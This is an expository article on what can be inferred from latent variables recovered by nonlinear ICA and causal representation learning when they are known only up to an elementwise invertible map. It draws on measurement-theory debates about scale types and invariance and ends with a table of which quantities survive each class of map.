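# What can be read from latent variables known only up to an elementwise invertible map

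## Why a learned coordinate is known only up to an elementwise map

Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) and causal representation learning are two families of statistical methods for recovering hidden variables from measurements that mix them together. For example, they might be used to recover individual voices from microphone recordings of a crowded room, or the heights of two balls from the pixels of a picture. Nonlinear ICA usually assumes that the hidden variables are statistically independent. Causal representation learning allows some of them to cause others, and tries to recover the causal graph too. Researchers in both fields have proved that recovery is possible under various conditions, but in the general theorems each hidden variable is recovered only on an unknown scale, which may stretch, squeeze or reverse the original one.

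Let z = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the *true factors*, the hidden variables that helped generate the data. An unknown invertible function f, the *mixing function*, maps them to the data, so x = f(z). A fitted model maps x back to n numbers. Each number is a *learned coordinate*, which has one value per observation and is meant to track one true factor. Because z is unobserved and f is unknown, the model can be fitted only to the distribution of x.

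Invertibility means that no two settings of the factors give the same data. Without it, the data could not determine the factors, and it can fail in ordinary cases. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that it fails for pictures of two indistinguishable objects, which look the same after the objects swap places.

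### Why independence is not enough

When f is linear, each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine them up to order and rescaling. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the intuition: a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements are the original factors. This fails with two or more Gaussian factors because rotating independent Gaussian variables of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

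With a nonlinear f the argument collapses. The statistician Georges Darmois gave the construction in 1952. Take two measurements x₁ and x₂, and keep x₁ as the first coordinate. For the second, use the quantile of x₂ among observations that have the same x₁:

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁).

A quantile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so the second coordinate is independent of the first, even though x₁ is still a mixture of both factors. The same procedure would produce an independent second coordinate if x₁ were replaced with almost any other function of the data. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, add that the procedure gives independent coordinates even when the true factors are dependent. Independent coordinates are therefore very weak evidence that a model has recovered the true factors.

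Knowing the distribution of each factor does not generally help identify the factors. If we convert each factor to a standard normal variable by matching quantiles, rotate the resulting cloud of points by 45 degrees, and convert back, the new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each is an equal blend of two factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the usual Gaussian assumption in the variational autoencoder, a common neural network for learning hidden variables, adds the rotation problem of the linear case to the nonlinear one.

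### What extra structure removes

In Darmois's construction, the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, but real data often have more structure. In a time series, factor i at one moment should also be independent of factor j at every earlier moment, which adds a constraint for each time lag. An observed *auxiliary variable*, such as a time segment, a class label or a country, may also shift the distributions of the factors while f stays the same. A dataset collected under one value of this variable is called an *environment*.

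Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that shows where the help comes from. Suppose that in segment τ each factor has a log-density of the form

log p(zᵢ | τ) = bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵢ(τ)·qᵢ(zᵢ),

where only the number λᵢ(τ) changes from segment to segment. The log-density of the data is the sum of these terms plus a term for how the inverse of f stretches volume. The stretching term is the same in every segment. Now let a second model, with its own coordinates ẑᵢ and its own functions q̂ᵢ, fit every segment equally well. Subtract segment 0 from segment τ on both sides. The b terms and the stretching terms cancel, and what remains is

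Σ αᵢ(τ)·qᵢ(zᵢ) = Σ α̂ᵢ(τ)·q̂ᵢ(ẑᵢ), with αᵢ(τ) = λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(0).

Each segment gives one such equation. If there are more segments than factors, and the segments vary enough, the equations imply that each q̂ᵢ(ẑᵢ) is a linear mixture of the qⱼ(zⱼ). Linear ICA can undo this mixture, which leaves q̂ᵢ(ẑᵢ) = qⱼ(zⱼ), so each learned coordinate corresponds to a single true factor.

But the equation only matches functions of the factors. In the simplest models q is the square, so the method recovers z² and loses the sign of z. Other assumptions give stronger results. The main theorem of *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) shows that each factor can be recovered up to an invertible function in the limit of infinite data. For suitable stationary time series, the unknown function is monotone. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*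 (2026) still describes the goal as recovery up to a permutation and component-wise transformations.

The number of environments needed depends on the other assumptions. Montagna and Locatello (*Causal learning with the invariance principle*, 2026) prove that two auxiliary environments besides the base one are enough when the mixing function follows an acyclic causal graph. General ICA results instead require a number of environments that grows in proportion to the number of factors.

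Another approach is to restrict f. Lachapelle and colleagues study *additive* mixing functions, where the data are a sum of parts and each part depends on its own factor or block of factors, such as a scene that is a sum of single-object images. The factors may be statistically dependent. In one experiment, the factors were the heights of two balls, and the training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half. An additive model reached an average rank agreement with the true heights of 91.5 out of 100, compared with 70.6 for a non-additive model. Both models reconstructed the pictures with very small error, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a coordinate tracks a factor.

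### Why the unknown scale stays

An *elementwise map* changes each coordinate separately by its own invertible function: h(z) = (h₁(z₁), …, hₙ(zₙ)). Take any such map, let z′ = h(z) be a rival set of factors, and give the rival the mixing function f′ = f∘h⁻¹, which first undoes h and then applies f. Then

f′(z′) = (f∘h⁻¹)(h(z))
= f(z) = x.

The two accounts agree on every single observation, so they agree on the distribution of the data as well.

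This algebra holds for any invertible map, including one that blends factors, and Lachapelle and colleagues state it in that generality. The extra assumptions usually rule out a blend, because it makes the variables dependent within a segment or makes an experiment that acted on one factor appear to act on two. An elementwise map does neither, so these assumptions don't rule it out. If zᵢ and zⱼ are independent, so are hᵢ(zᵢ) and hⱼ(zⱼ), in every segment and at every time lag. An additive mixing function also stays additive, because each part still depends on its own variable. Assumptions about which factors go together, or which ones change, can therefore rule out blending without fixing the scale of any single factor.

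Solutions that fit the data equally well, and that more data of the same kind cannot separate, form an *equivalence class*. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes the usual class as Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*π(j)), where Z* stands for the true factors, π is an unknown reordering and each ψⱼ is an unknown invertible function of one variable. Some theorems leave a smaller class but require stronger assumptions about the factors' distribution or the mixing function. For example, in the theorem in *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026), only order, sign and a shift remain undetermined.

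### Experiments do not fix the scale either

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) examines whether intervening on the factors can determine what observing them cannot, with as few restrictions as possible. The hidden variables cause one another along an acyclic graph G. Each variable has a *mechanism*, its distribution given its direct causes, and an intervention replaces one or more mechanisms. The mixing function and the mechanisms can have any smooth shape, and the researcher does not know which mechanisms an intervention replaced.

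A candidate solution is a pair: an unmixing function, which turns data into coordinates, and a graph. Under their Definition 2.6, two pairs (h₁, G₁) and (h₂, G₂) are equivalent when

h₂ = P∘φ∘h₁,

where φ is an elementwise map that is smooth with a smooth inverse, and P reorders the coordinates in a way that carries G₁ onto G₂. The condition on P matters. If V₁ and V₂ both cause V₃, then V₁ and V₂ may trade names, but neither can trade with V₃.

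Enough interventions narrow the solutions to this class. A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. With two variables, it takes one environment without intervention and one perfect intervention on each variable, provided the mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. With more variables, two distinct perfect interventions on each are enough.

Their Proposition 3.1 shows that interventional data can go no further. Let Z be any set of coordinates equivalent to the true variables V. For every intervention on V there is an intervention on Z that changes the same number of mechanisms and produces exactly the same distribution of data. The proof builds it explicitly. Suppose the experimenter replaces the mechanism of Vᵢ by a new density p̃ᵢ, and let ψ be the map from Z back to V. Leaving the reordering aside, the matching new mechanism for Zᵢ is

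q̃ᵢ(zᵢ | causes) = p̃ᵢ(ψᵢ(zᵢ) | ψ(causes)) · |dψᵢ/dzᵢ|.

The densities before and after applying the elementwise map ψ are related by the usual change-of-variables formula. Because ψ acts on each variable separately, the formula also applies to each mechanism separately, and the mechanisms that the experimenter left alone remain unchanged by the intervention. For example, an intervention that raises V₁ by one unit multiplies exp(V₁) by e. Both descriptions refer to the same intervention on the same variable, and we cannot use the data to choose between them.

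More experiments of this kind would therefore not determine the scale. That requires a different kind of information, such as the size of an intervention in known units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with this ambiguity cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but they prove that the ambiguity does not affect one measure of the strength of each causal influence.

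### Monotone maps and reversal

If a factor ranges over an interval and its unknown function φ is continuous and invertible, then φ is *monotone*, meaning it either always increases or always decreases. *The continuous inverse function theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh's School of Mathematics, gives a short proof. Suppose φ(a) < φ(b) for some a < b, and φ(c) < φ(a) for some c between them. Because φ is continuous, it must take the value φ(a) again somewhere between c and b. Two inputs then share one output, so φ is not invertible. A similar argument rules out φ(c) > φ(b).

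Such a map either preserves the order of all cases or reverses it completely, which is called a *reversal*. Each coordinate can be reversed independently, since the algebra above allows hᵢ to be zᵢ ↦ −zᵢ for some factors and not for others. So n coordinates have 2ⁿ possible patterns of direction, all with the same fit. Learning the direction of one coordinate, say from a case whose true value is obviously high, doesn't determine the direction of any other.

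Without continuity, an invertible map need not preserve or reverse the order of a factor's values. For example, a map on a factor between 0 and 1 can leave values below ½ alone and send every u from ½ upwards to 3/2 − u. This map is invertible but jumps at ½, and it keeps the order of the lower half while reversing the upper half. If such maps are allowed, we can tell from the coordinate only whether two cases have the same value of the factor, not which has more. Most theorems in this field exclude these maps by assuming smoothness, but that assumption can fail in practice. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives the example of unordered data, such as the set of objects in an image.

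If a factor's range has gaps, even a continuous invertible map need not be monotonic over the whole range. For a factor that takes values only from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, the map must be monotonic on each interval, but it can increase on one and decrease on the other, or put the upper interval below the lower one. In the extreme case, the factor takes only a few separate values, and any relabelling of them is continuous.

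With several factors, gaps can even change which factor a coordinate follows. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) gives an example from Lachapelle and colleagues in which the possible combinations of two factors form two disconnected regions. The first coordinate follows the first factor in one region and the second factor in the other. This switch is possible because no continuous path joins the regions. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore assume a connected range when they extend their guarantee from small neighbourhoods to all of the data, and their additive model recovered the factors less well in experiments that broke this assumption.

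A connected range is still not always enough. If the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a U, each value of z₂ near the top occurs on both arms. A coordinate can then follow one function of z₂ on the left arm and a different one on the right, while depending on z₂ alone near every point. *Mechanistic Independence* excludes this case by requiring that the range have no holes and that it stay in one piece when any single factor is held fixed. The U fails the second requirement because fixing z₂ near the top leaves two pieces. Separate regions, at least, are visible in the data, because a continuous invertible f maps gaps in the factors to gaps in the data. Well-separated clusters in the data are therefore a reason to distrust an ordering that runs across them.

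### Two laboratories

For example, the two true factors, z₁ and z₂, might each be standard normal, with correlation 0.8. Two laboratories receive the same data x = f(z₁, z₂), and each fits its own model.

- Laboratory A reports (z₁, z₂).
- Laboratory B reports (exp(2·z₁), −exp(2·z₂)).

B's first coordinate is an increasing function of the first factor. Its second coordinate is a decreasing function of the second factor, so there the high and low cases have changed places. B's mixing function undoes both changes before applying A's:

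f_B(a, b) = f(½·ln a, ½·ln(−b)).

For every observation x, f_B maps B's coordinates to f(z₁, z₂), which equals x. A and B assign the data the same probability density, and their densities would also be the same under any intervention, by Proposition 3.1.

Definition 2.6 requires maps of the whole number line onto itself, but the exponential reaches only the positive half. This is not a problem, because von Kügelgen and colleagues note that their requirement of densities over the whole space can be relaxed to a product of intervals. B's coordinates fill such a product, with one covering the positive half-line and the other the negative half-line.

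The factors are correlated, so plain ICA, which assumes independent factors, does not apply. Both laboratories need interventions or a restricted mixing function to recover the factors even up to an elementwise map. Laboratory A happens to have the true factors but cannot tell this from the data. The bell shape of its coordinates is not evidence, because the mixing function could equally have acted on factors with the lopsided distributions that Laboratory B found.

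## How to test whether a quantity can be read from the coordinate

Laboratories A and B fit the same data equally well, so the data cannot show which is right where their coordinates disagree. To test any quantity, we first identify the class of maps that can relate one equally good fit to another. We then write the quantity as a function of the fitted model, apply an arbitrary map from that class, and check whether the value changes.

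### Finding the class of maps

The class depends on the theorem behind the model, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, give a general way to work it out. Suppose two groups fit mixing functions f_a and f_b. Decoding a point with f_a and then inverting f_b gives the map from the first group's coordinates to the second's:

A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)).

By their Theorem 2.2, two equally good fits can differ by a map exactly when some pair of mixing functions allowed by the model produces that map and the map carries one allowed distribution of the factors onto another. Assumptions about the mixing function and about the factors can therefore both shrink the class of such maps. Extra environments shrink it too, because the same map must then carry an allowed distribution onto an allowed distribution in every environment.

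Factor analysis and linear ICA are both linear models, but they leave different classes of transformations. In factor analysis, the data are a linear function of independent standard normal factors, plus noise. Rotating the factors does not change their distribution, but stretching one would change its variance from 1, so the class contains only rotations, which mix the coordinates. Linear ICA does not fix the factors' distributions, and its class contains only rescaling and reordering. A statement such as "this case has twice as much of the factor as that one" can therefore hold in linear ICA but is meaningless in factor analysis.

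Several theorems of different strength may also apply to one model. The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) is a neural network model in which an auxiliary variable shifts the distribution of the factors. Its basic theorem, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy restate it, guarantees recovery only up to a linear mixture of functions of the factors. The proof with segments reached the same stage before linear ICA undid the mixture. Because the mixture may blend the factors, the basic theorem does not guarantee even the order of cases on one coordinate. Stronger theorems for the same model remove the blending, but they need further assumptions about the mixing function, which anyone relying on the stronger conclusion has to check.

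Four classes cover most cases in which the theorem does separate the factors:

- *rescaling*, z ↦ az, with a ≠ 0
- *affine* maps, z ↦ az + b, with a ≠ 0
- *monotone* maps
- *any invertible* map of one variable

Each class contains the ones above it, so a quantity that is unchanged by every map in one class is also unchanged by every map in the classes above it. All four classes include maps that reverse the coordinate's direction. The numbering of the coordinates is usually arbitrary, so a second research group can't interpret a claim about "coordinate 3" until someone has matched the two sets of coordinates.

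### Two groups, one output

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call the use of a fitted model a *task*, and they split it into two functions. Let θ = (f, P) be the fitted mixing function and factor distribution, and let x be the observations. The function s(θ, x) selects points in the space of coordinates, for example the coordinates of every observation. The function t then computes the output from the model, the observations and the selected points. Under their Definition 3, the task is *identifiable* if

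t(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = t(θ′, x, s(θ′, x))

for every dataset x and every pair of fits θ and θ′ that imply the same distribution of data. In words, two research groups with equivalent fits must reach the same output.

Proposition 3.1 turns this into a calculation. Let Aθ be the model after a map A has changed its coordinates, so that its mixing function is f∘A⁻¹ and its factor distribution is that of A(z). The task is identifiable exactly when θ and Aθ give the same output for every A in the class. It is enough to check two things: that the selected points move with the map, s(Aθ, x) = A(s(θ, x)), and that the output is unaffected when they do, t(Aθ, x, A(z)) = t(θ, x, z). Then

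t(Aθ, x, s(Aθ, x)) = t(Aθ, x, A(s(θ, x)))
= t(θ, x, s(θ, x)).

A quantity fails the test if even one map in the class changes its value. Showing that it passes requires an argument that covers every map in the class, so trying a logarithm and a cube is not enough.

Tasks often fail because they select points by fixed coordinate values, which do not change when the coordinates are transformed. Suppose both laboratories decode the point (1, −1) to see what a case with those coordinates looks like. Laboratory A gets f(1, −1), but Laboratory B gets f(½·ln 1, ½·ln 1) = f(0, 0), which is a different picture. The pictures differ because the same values mean different things in the two models. If each laboratory instead decodes the point where both its coordinates are at their medians, A uses (0, 0), B uses (1, −1), and both get f(0, 0).

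Xi and Bloem-Reddy give independence testing as an example of a task that passes. Some causal discovery methods check whether an observed variable is independent of a learned coordinate. Two variables U and V are independent if and only if h(U) and k(V) are independent for all functions h and k, so an elementwise invertible map cannot change the answer. This argument concerns the true distribution, but with a finite sample, a test that uses distances between coordinate values can give the two laboratories different p-values, while a test that uses only ranks cannot.

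Two groups can agree on a wrong number if the model excludes the true mixing function or the true factor distribution. If the model allows both, the true factors are one member of the equivalence class, so an output that is the same for every member is the output that the true factors would give.

Researchers can easily produce agreement by convention. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that fixing the factor distributions in enough environments, before fitting the mixing function, can leave only one solution. Every task is then identifiable, but the researcher has chosen the distributions, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge that how to choose them remains unresolved. Laboratories A and B could do something similar by converting their first coordinates to standard normal variables. They would then report identical gaps between cases. Those gaps would correctly describe the cases' quantiles on a normal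 scale, but they would match the gaps in the factor itself only if the factor were normal.

### Invariant, equivariant, and invariant up to sign

An *invariant* quantity has the same value for every solution. For example, if three cases have values a < b < c on some coordinate, an increasing map h preserves their order and a decreasing one reverses it. The middle case stays the same, so "b lies between a and c" is invariant under every monotone map.

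An *equivariant* quantity changes along with the coordinate. The median m of a variable z satisfies P(z ≤ m) ≥ ½ and P(z ≥ m) ≥ ½. If h is increasing, z ≤ m exactly when h(z) ≤ h(m), so h(m) satisfies the same two conditions for h(z). If h is decreasing, the two conditions swap but still hold. So median(h(z)) = h(median(z)). The median's value depends on the scale, but both laboratories will identify the same case as the median. This fails if software averages the two middle values of an even-sized sample. The values 1 and 9 have a midpoint of 5, but their square roots have a midpoint of 2, which corresponds to 4 on the original scale.

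The mean is equivariant only under affine maps. Laboratory A's first coordinate has mean 0, while Laboratory B's is exp(2z₁), which has mean e², about 7.39. A case at B's mean has z₁ = ½·ln(e²) = 1, one standard deviation above a case at A's mean. The two laboratories would therefore call different cases average, one at the 50th percentile and the other at the 84th.

A quantity is *invariant up to sign* if a reversal changes its sign and nothing else. Let σ(a, b) be +1 if case b is higher than case a and −1 if it is lower. An increasing map leaves σ unchanged, and a decreasing map multiplies it by −1 for every pair of cases. The whole coordinate therefore has a single unknown sign, so knowing the true order of one pair determines the order of all the others.

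### Scale types and meaningfulness

The same idea arose much earlier in psychology. From 1932 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and reached no agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in the transformations that leave the scale as good as before:

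- A *nominal* scale allows any one-to-one replacement, as with the numbers on football shirts.
- An *ordinal* scale allows any increasing function, as with the hardness of minerals.
- An *interval* scale allows ax + b, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- A *ratio* scale allows only ax, as with length and weight.

Later writers call these the *permissible* or *admissible* transformations. Apart from reversal, they are the four classes of map listed above. A coordinate that a theorem recovers up to a monotone map is therefore on an ordinal scale of unknown direction. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, include decreasing maps in their definition of an ordinal scale, and attribute the usual restriction to increasing maps to "hallowed customs and practices". They also define other types, such as a scale that preserves the order of differences without being linear, and note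 that there are infinitely many. It is therefore better to test a quantity against the exact class of maps in the theorem than against the nearest of Stevens's four scale types.

Suppes and Zinnes stress that nobody can determine a scale's type from the numbers alone. One also has to know which relations between the objects the numbers represent, such as which mineral scratches which. For a learned coordinate, the theorem's assumptions provide this information.

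Stevens concluded that a statistic suits a scale if it is invariant under the scale's transformations. Any increasing map keeps the case at the median at the median, but only a linear map is sure to keep the case at the mean at the mean. He departed from this criterion when he reserved rank correlation for interval scales because it treats successive ranks as equally spaced. An increasing map doesn't change the ranks, so it doesn't change any statistic computed from them, and rank correlation is therefore suitable for ordinal scales by his own criterion.

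Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, applied the criterion to hypotheses instead of statistics. A statement that uses numerical quantities is *empirically meaningful* only if the appropriate transformations leave its truth value unchanged. "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" meets this condition, but "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" does not, because its truth depends on the unit.

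His example with an ordinal scale is closer to how a learned coordinate is used. A psychologist has a test whose scores only rank people, and proposes that the person with the lower ratio of score to age has the lower IQ. Person a is 7 years old and scores 3, and person b is 12 and scores 7. Since 3/7 < 7/12, the hypothesis predicts a lower IQ for a. An increasing map that sends 3 to 6 and leaves 7 unchanged keeps the two people in the same order, but 6/7 > 7/12, so the prediction is reversed. If a has the higher IQ, the hypothesis is false with the first set of scores and true with the second. Dividing a learned coordinate by age, dose or income causes the same problem, even when the divisor has well-defined units.

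Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, follows a 1965 paper by Adams, Fagot and Robinson in insisting that only statements, not statistics, can be meaningful or meaningless. For example, on an interval scale, "group 1 has a higher mean than group 2" is meaningful, but "the means of groups 1 and 2 add up to the mean of group 3" is not, because its truth depends on where the zero is. On a ratio scale, the statement about the sum becomes meaningful, but the corresponding statement about a product is still meaningless. A list of permitted statistics would miss these differences, since all three statements use the mean.

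A statement that fails the test in general can still pass it for a particular dataset. For example, if every case in one group is above every case in another, no increasing map can reverse the order of their means. A statement can also pass without being informative. Suppes notes that "the mass is 4 or it is not 4" is true in every unit. Similarly, two laboratories with equivalent models will agree on how well the models reconstruct the data, but that number doesn't describe any single factor.

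### The objection that numbers are just numbers

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed these ideas into an axiomatic theory in the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement*, which Hand calls the field's magnum opus. Luce had pointed out in 1959 that if permissible transformations alter the interpretation of a statistic, conclusions based on it depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Many statisticians rejected this as a rule for choosing methods.

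The most famous objection is a parable by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, in which a retired professor sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers originally in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. The gap is (4.0/16.0)·√1600 = 10 standard errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a gap that large has a probability below 1 in 100. The professor protests that shirt numbers only identify players and cannot be added. The statistician answers that the numbers "don't remember where they came from". The professor then checks more than a billion random samples from the machine and finds only two with means as extreme, which confirms the calculation.

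Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, replied that arithmetic of this kind gives "precisely meaningless" information about the players. That is correct, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain why the statistician's conclusion still seems so reasonable. The statistician concludes that someone has probably tampered with the machine. The shirt numbers only name the players, but their mean also measures how far a machine is biased towards low numbers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom imagine mixing the output of two machines in equal parts, which averages their biases, and prove that this puts bias on an interval scale. The statistician's test is therefore suitable for conclusions about bias. They add that Lord, a year after the parable, recommended nonparametric statistics for conclusions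 about an ordinal property that should not depend on the scale.

An engineer who wants to know whether a software update has changed a model's outputs can compare the coordinate's mean before and after, because the mean is a good summary of the numbers the model produces. A clinician can't use the same comparison to find out whether patients now have more of the hidden factor, because that question is about the factor itself rather than the model's outputs.

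Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue more broadly that data do not have a fixed scale type. In their example, the hosts of a reception gave out raffle tickets numbered consecutively from 1 as people arrived, and ticket 126 won. One guest used the number as a name, to check whether she had won, and then as a count, remarking that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room. A guest with ticket 56 used it as a position in the order of arrival and realised that he had arrived too early to win. Each use was legitimate because the guests knew how the tickets had been handed out.

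This argument is strong against software that asks for a scale type and then blocks certain analyses, but weak against testing conclusions. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend checking, after an analysis, whether the data can plausibly have the scale that the conclusion needs. The test described here is such a check, and it leaves people free to calculate a mean or explore the data however they like.

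They also argue that some statistics, such as the trimmed mean, fit none of Stevens's types. A trimmed mean discards a share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, so it ranges from the ordinary mean when nothing is trimmed to the median when nearly everything is. The invariance test still gives a clear answer for it. A symmetrically trimmed mean is equivariant under affine maps, but not under monotone maps in general if the values it averages differ.

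Velleman and Wilkinson report an objection from the statistician John Tukey that is harder to answer. Real instruments are never calibrated perfectly, so hardly any measurement is on an exact interval scale. If the errors are small, treating the data as merely ordinal throws away a great deal of information. Stevens similarly granted means on ordinal scales a "pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results. Both points depend on having some reason to think the scale is roughly linear. A theorem that recovers a factor up to a monotone map gives no such reason, since it is equally compatible with z₁ and exp(2z₁). The reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as known units or a comparison with an established instrument.

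A final way to avoid the problem is to deny that there is a factor behind the coordinate. Hand calls this *operational* measurement, in which the procedure defines the quantity and there are no alternative scales. He thinks the latent variables of the behavioural sciences are often best understood this way. This position is consistent, and useful for prediction, provided that everyone uses the same frozen model. But someone who takes it cannot also claim to have recovered a variable that helped generate the data, which is the usual reason for wanting an identifiability theorem.

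### Why ranks are all that remains

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Maximal invariant* defines a *maximal invariant* as an invariant statistic that takes different values on any two samples unless some map in the class turns one into the other. Every other invariant statistic is a function of it. For example, a point's squared distance from the origin is a maximal invariant under rotations about the origin. The ranks are a maximal invariant under increasing maps of a single coordinate, so the quantities that pass the test for those maps are exactly the functions of the ranks.

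To prove this, let u = (u₁, …, u_m) be one coordinate's values for m cases. An increasing map preserves their ranks, so the ranks are invariant. Now let v = (v₁, …, v_m) be any other sample in which each case has the same rank as in u, and suppose for the moment that there are no ties. Let u₍ₖ₎ and v₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest values in u and v. Join neighbouring points in the list (u₍₁₎, v₍₁₎), …, (u₍ₘ₎, v₍ₘ₎) with straight lines, which all slope upwards because both coordinates increase along the list. Continuing the graph beyond the two end points with slope 1 gives a continuous increasing function h with h(uⱼ) = vⱼ for every case j.

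Now let T be any statistic that increasing maps leave unchanged. Then

T(v) = T(h(u)) = T(u).

T has the same value for any two samples with the same ranks, so it is a function of the ranks. If there are ties, one can plot each distinct value once. If the theorem requires smooth maps, one can round off the corners without making the function decrease anywhere.

No statistic that detects outliers from the gaps between values can be invariant. For example, the samples (0.1, 0.5, 3.0) and (2, 40, 41) have the same ranks, so an increasing map turns one into the other. In the first sample, the third value looks like an outlier because it is more than six times as far from the second value as the first value is. In the second sample, the first value looks like the outlier.

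If the map can reverse order, the ranks are known only up to replacing every rank r in the coordinate with m + 1 − r. With several coordinates, each has its own map, so the maximal invariant is the table of ranks with one column per coordinate, up to reversing whole columns. The table still shows which ranks occur together, so it contains information about dependence (the copula, discussed under "Measuring dependence between coordinates").

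Under rescaling, the maximal invariant is the set of ratios uⱼ/u₁, if the first value is not zero. Under affine maps, it is the set of ratios of differences, (uⱼ − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁), if the first two values differ. Under arbitrary invertible maps, it is only the pattern of ties. If all the values in a sample are different, as they normally are for a continuous factor, that pattern is the same for every sample and contains no information.

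### What the decoder and the data add

The proof applies to statistics computed from the coordinate's values alone. A task, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy define it, can also use the fitted mixing function and the observations, and some of these tasks give results in real units.

Suppose that the data include blood pressure, and that a model has a coordinate ẑᵢ = h(zᵢ) for some invertible h. Then, for any case a,

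E[blood pressure | ẑᵢ = ẑᵢ(a)] = E[blood pressure | zᵢ = zᵢ(a)],

because both conditions select exactly the same people, the level set of case a. The average is in millimetres of mercury, and any invertible map leaves it unchanged. In practice few people share an exact value, so an analyst has to average over neighbours. Choosing the fifty nearest on each side by rank keeps the result the same under monotone maps. Choosing everyone within 0.1 of the case does not, because 0.1 means something different to each laboratory.

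The decoder works for a similar reason. Changing the coordinate by h also changes the mixing function from f to f∘h⁻¹, so the decoded output stays the same. Distances measured through the decoder can therefore be meaningful even when distances between coordinate values are not (see "Extra information that makes distances and magnitudes readable").

### Common quantities under the four classes of map

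In the table, "same" means invariant, "sign" means invariant up to sign, "moves" means equivariant, and "no" means the quantity fails the test in general. Each coordinate has its own unknown map, which may reverse the order of its values, and the two groups have already matched their coordinates.

| Quantity | Rescaling | Affine | Monotone | Any invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two cases have the same value | same | same | same | same |
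| Which of three cases is in the middle | same | same | same | no |
| Which of two cases is higher | sign | sign | sign | no |
| Rank of a case, counted from the middle rank | sign | sign | sign | no |
| Median | moves | moves | moves | no |
| Mean | moves | moves | no | no |
| Which of two groups has the higher mean | sign | sign | no | no |
| Gap between two cases, in standard deviations | sign | sign | no | no |
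| Ratio of one gap to another | same | same | no | no |
| Ratio of one value to another | same | no | no | no |
| Pearson correlation of two coordinates | sign | sign | no | no |
| Rank correlation of two coordinates | sign | sign | sign | no |
| Independence or mutual information of two coordinates, in the population | same | same | same | same |
| Average of an observed variable over a level set | same | same | same | same |
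| Data decoded after setting a coordinate to 1 | no | no | no | no |

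## Reading one coordinate: ranks, thresholds and shifts

Suppose a theorem guarantees that ẑ = h(z) for one coordinate, where h is an unknown monotone map. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats such a coordinate as a measurement of the factor and calls h the *measurement function*. The coordinate is like an unmarked thermometer. Its column moves whenever the temperature changes, but we don't know how many degrees a centimetre represents or whether the tube is upside down.

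Reading a coordinate this way requires a theorem that identifies individual factors. Li and colleagues also describe weaker results that recover only blocks of factors. In that case, one coordinate may mix all the factors in its block, and even the order of its values has no clear meaning.

### Level sets, order and thresholds

Because h is invertible, two cases have the same ẑ exactly when they have the same z. Laboratories A and B therefore divide the observations into the same level sets but number them differently. In the pictures of two balls, a level set of the first ball's height contains every picture with that ball at a given height, and only the second ball's position varies within the set. Level sets can be read even if h jumps, although the order of cases then cannot.

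If h is monotone, the level sets also have an order, up to reversal. Thresholds then make sense as divisions of cases, but not as numbers. For an increasing h,

{z > c} = {ẑ > h(c)},

and for a decreasing h the right-hand side becomes {ẑ < h(c)}. Any group that A can separate with a cut-off on its first coordinate, B can separate too, but with a different cut-off. A cut-off of 2 selects the top 2.3% of cases in A and the top 36% in B, because B's value of 2 corresponds to z₁ = ½·ln 2 ≈ 0.35. The laboratories can exchange a threshold if they define it by a case ("everyone above patient 17") or by a share ("the highest 5%").

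A share defines a threshold through a quantile. Let Q(p) be the smallest value with at least a share p of the cases at or below it. Hanbali and Linders (2025), in *Monotone tail functions*, restate the standard rules, which for a continuous h are

Q_ẑ(p) = h(Q_z(p)) if h is increasing,
Q_ẑ(p) = h(Q_z(1 − p)) if h is decreasing.

The 90th percentile of a reversed coordinate therefore corresponds to the 10th percentile of the factor. The second rule needs a small correction at a gap in the distribution. If exactly half of the cases lie below the gap and half above it, every point in the gap is a median. The definition picks the lower edge, which on a reversed coordinate corresponds to the factor's upper edge.

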